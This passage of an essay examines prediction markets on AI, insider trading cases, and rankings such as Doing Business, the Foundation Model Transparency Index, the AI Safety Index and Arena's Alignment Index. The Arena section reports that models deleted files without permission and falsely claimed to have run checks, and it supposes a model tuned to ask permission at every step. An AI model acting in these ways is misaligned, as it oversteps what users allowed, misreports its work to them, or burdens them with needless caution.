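Odds might influence people even if nobody learns anything new from them. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a public price can help people coordinate. For example, many donors may privately doubt a candidate but hesitate to withdraw support alone. When a well-known market shows the candidate's chances collapsing, each donor can infer that the others have seen it too. They may then all withdraw together, which could help cause the defeat the market predicted.

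Nechepurenko expects this effect only when the price is easy to understand, the change lasts, people consider the market credible, and they care about what others will do. Donors, party leaders and journalists should respond more than ordinary voters. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Trump's price on Polymarket rose by 11.1 points, but four hours later it was only 2.0 points above its pre-debate level. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by 10.9 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the July change would have a much stronger influence.

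That prediction remains mostly untested. Nechepurenko proposes an index of how credible a price change is, but estimates parts of it by judgement and doesn't compare it with what donors or officials later did. The index also scores one-sided trading higher because it can reflect agreement. But a manipulator would also produce one-sided trading, and could use many accounts to make it look like a consensus.

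Coordination matters in AI too. A software company may want to build on the model that other developers will use, and an investor may prefer a lab that can easily raise more money, so high odds could help a lab attract software companies and investors. High odds are less likely to be self-fulfilling in a contract on Arena's rankings, because Arena's votes are blind. The odds would have to affect the models first, for example by attracting money that pays for a better one.

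### Trading by employees of OpenAI and Google

An employee who knows that a strong model will come out next week can profit by buying a contract before the public finds out. This doesn't require moving the price to impress observers or changing the result.

OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a message from its head of applications, Fidji Simo. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, adds that company policy bans using such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so it isn't clear whether any concerned a ranking.

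Trading records suggest that this was not an isolated case. Wired reported an analysis that flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events as suspicious. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on it, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Large, well-timed bets from new accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that an employee was involved. An outsider might have noticed a clue, and several of the accounts could belong to one person.

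The best-documented prosecution concerns bets on Google search rankings, not on an AI release. Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, used an internal tool to see confidential data behind "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches, and bet on which names would top it. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The charges, unsealed on 27 May 2026, are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, filed a civil complaint the same day.

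These are allegations, and Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Google put him on leave and said that using confidential information to bet is a serious violation of its policy, according to Coin Insider.

The law firm Debevoise describes the case against Spagnuolo as the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company (*DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge*, 2026). Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland, and the firm sees the charges as a sign that American authorities will pursue insiders abroad. If the case succeeds, it could deter AI researchers from betting on their employers' models, because the same kinds of law would apply to them.

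One reason to allow insiders in prediction markets is that their trades make prices more accurate. A ban could leave fewer people able to recognise and correct false odds on an AI contract. But insiders profit at the expense of other traders, and their bets can reveal a company's plans. Some employees could also rig their bets by influencing the result. A manager, for example, could delay a release until after the deciding hour or choose which version to enter on Arena.

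### Whether anyone has moved Arena to win a bet

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has moved Arena's ranking to win a bet. The closest is the unverified, anonymous Reddit claim. The OpenAI and Google cases concern people accused of knowing a result early, not of changing it.

The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attacker would have good reason to keep quiet and a lab's lead can change for many innocent reasons just before a contract settles. The contracts are also getting large enough to tempt attackers. If 1% of the January contract's volume had been one trader's winning bet at 40 cents, the profit would have been about $435,000, close to the estimated cost of attacking a defended leaderboard.

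Polymarket's trades are public, so outsiders can look for large bets on a lab shortly before its score rises. The names behind the accounts are not public, and only Arena's records could connect the bettors to the votes.

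## Before-and-after comparisons of rankings meant to change conduct

Colleges, borrowers and AI labs have tried to influence rankings for their own benefit. Some publishers, in turn, use rankings to change how countries or companies behave. This can be legitimate, especially when the publisher is open about its aims. Law schools' response to *U.S. News* suggests that rankings can change conduct, but not always for the better.

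### The World Bank's Doing Business index

*Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual report on how easy a country's regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. It grew to cover 190 countries with 12 sets of indicators, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Ten of those sets counted towards an overall "ease of doing business" ranking.

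Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *The Power of Ranking* that the index gave the Bank considerable influence over business regulation, even though it had no explicit mandate in that area. They say rankings work by changing the views of people a government cares about, such as foreign investors and voters, who then put pressure on the government.

Using media analyses and data on reforms, Doshi and colleagues found that governments changed their regulations in response to the World Bank's public Ease of Doing Business ranking. In a survey experiment, the ranking affected how professional investors saw investment opportunities. They also describe how Indian government agencies worked together to improve the country's rank, which rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

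The experiment tests the role of investors directly, which a comparison of reforms before and after the ranking can't do. However, it measured opinions in a survey, not where investors put their money.

Governments' plans are good evidence that they cared about the ranking. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reports that Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20, and that Rwanda cited one of the indicators in its national development strategy. These plans don't show that businesses benefited. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index's estimates of how long official procedures took with what firms reported in surveys, and found that the estimates were a poor guide to firms' experience. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by changing the law, even if its officials carried on as before.

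### Altered data and the end of the index

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated its Doing Business ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government. He then retracted the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought a conspiracy unlikely but considered the index's numbers no more credible than Romer's theory.

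The Bank suspended the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in its data. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition, which kept the country in 78th place instead of 85th. WilmerHale found that they had acted under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China. It also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her, and the Fund's board kept her in the job. The Bank closed the index on the day it released the report.

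The index's success partly caused the scandal. Once a rank mattered to investors and voters, a government with influence at the Bank could gain more from lobbying than from reform. Any publisher that depends on those it ranks faces a similar risk. Arena, for example, sells evaluations to labs.

The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It draws on surveys of firms as well as experts, which makes it harder to score well with laws that officials ignore. It gives separate scores without an overall ranking. This probably reduces the temptation to tamper with the data, but it may also reduce the pressure to reform, since a president can no longer promise voters a place in the top 40.

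### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 researchers, mostly at Stanford, began scoring AI companies on how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the aim is to increase transparency as well as measure it.

The index consists of 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough information. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much energy the final training run used. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and companies can respond before publication.

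The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall came from changes in the method and the choice of companies.

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include information that had not been public. On average, companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The index very probably caused these disclosures, because the companies made them in response to its questions.

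For 2025 the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, changed 36 and left nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these averaged 21.5 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, so the researchers compiled six of the 13 reports themselves. Company-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled.

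Following the same six companies through all three editions removes the effect of newcomers.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index. Their average score fell by about six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Among the seven that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by only about two points, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset most of the other companies' losses. These comparisons still include the effect of stricter indicators.

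Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and competition as reasons for secrecy. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary.

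IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 points to a record 95, and the company disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know more about a model before building on it. The index, IBM's customers, or both may have encouraged the company to disclose more.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 it began grading AI companies on safety. According to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose was "not to shame anybody" but to give companies an incentive to improve. He hoped executives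 would respond to the grades as universities respond to the *U.S. News* rankings, though some universities have responded in ways that make the comparison less reassuring.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Its seven panellists include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and Sneha Revanur, who leads a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Panellists read evidence from public sources and a company survey, then grade the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

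| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ | C | C− |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ | C+ | C |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ | C | C |

Most of the improvement came between the first two editions, when the institute also changed the indicators and some of the panel. Grades have hardly changed since. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 on a four-point scale, crossing the grade boundary at 2.3.

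Meta rose from sixth to fourth in July 2026 after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute had graded all four companies in every edition of the index. The index did not prevent this retreat, though the retreat might have gone further without it.

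Companies have said little in public about their grades. In July 2025 Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* that its safety work went well beyond what the assessment captured. When Reuters asked xAI about the December edition, it got what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies."

### Arena's alignment leaderboard

On 8 October 2026 Arena launched its Alignment Index, which scores models' behaviour rather than companies' disclosures. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists the index's three measures as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which users had them carry out real tasks.

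Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had several models near the top of the preliminary table, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not.

Arena argues that fixed tests stop working once models recognise them, and that using real sessions avoids the problem. A lab could still raise its score in unhelpful ways, for example by making its model ask permission before every small step. Such a model would take few unauthorised actions, but many users would find it tiresome.

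It is too early to tell whether the table has changed any lab's behaviour. Arena found that newer generations of models were already better aligned before the table existed, so further improvement would not by itself show that the table worked.

### The argument for ranking companies on safety and openness

The case for these rankings is that competition for standing improves conduct. It depends on four premises:

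1. Companies care how they compare with their rivals.
2. Improving their conduct is an attractive way to raise their scores.
3. The ranking measures conduct that matters.
4. Companies would improve less without it.

There is some evidence that companies care about their scores. After seeing their preliminary transparency scores in 2025, they corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly ten points. But ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not take part, and one said its team was too busy. Five of the largest developers, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, finished between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Tegmark doubts that companies have enough incentive to put safety first without regulation,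 according to a *Los Angeles Times* article carried by Magzter.

Companies can raise their scores by changing their documents instead of their conduct, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that their conduct will improve. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and much of it concerns documents, such as publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. A company could publish a whistleblower policy without treating whistleblowers any better.

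The institute's panel tries to look beyond documents. It considered the quality of Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Published promises are also useful because outsiders can notice when a company breaks them. For example, it was possible to report that four companies had weakened their pause commitments only because the companies had published them. For the transparency index, disclosure is the conduct the researchers want, so this objection applies mainly when companies disclose things that aren't useful. The 2025 indicators are stricter partly for that reason.

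Deciding which conduct matters also requires value judgements. The World Bank removed an indicator on hiring and firing from its ranking after trade unions objected that it rewarded weak protection for workers. The transparency index gives every indicator one point, so how companies acquire data, with 12 indicators, counts for more than risks, with five. In the AI Safety Index, xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks but worse on current harms, so different weights could rank xAI above both.

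The publishers reply that they show their criteria and score each area separately, so readers can apply their own weights. This is a good answer for first place in the AI Safety Index, since Anthropic led five of the six areas and would stay first under most weightings. It is less helpful to readers who disagree about what the index should measure. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic came first despite the panel's criticism of its military work. A reader who considers such work disqualifying can't make the ranking reflect that by changing the weights.

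Safety scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which introduces another public alignment leaderboard, cites earlier research showing that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A lab could climb a leaderboard built on such benchmarks just by releasing a more capable model, and then present the higher rank as progress on safety.

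The premise that companies would improve less without the ranking is the hardest to test because there is no comparison group. Every leading AI company is in at least one of these indexes while also facing new laws, lawsuits and customer demands. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

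Wan and colleagues cite the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. But Meta's and Mistral's scores fell sharply in the same index, so counting only the successes would exaggerate its effect. The new information in companies' 2024 reports is better evidence of the index's effect, though only on disclosure.

Publishers could create a comparison group by randomly choosing which indicators to publish. The transparency researchers could write 200 indicators, publish a random 100, and keep the rest secret until the next edition, while recording what companies disclose on all of them. If disclosure rose from 40% to 50% on the published indicators and from 40% to 43% on the secret ones, the best estimate of the effect of publishing an indicator would be seven percentage points. The index's total effect could be larger, because it might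 also make companies more open in general, which would raise disclosure on the secret indicators too.
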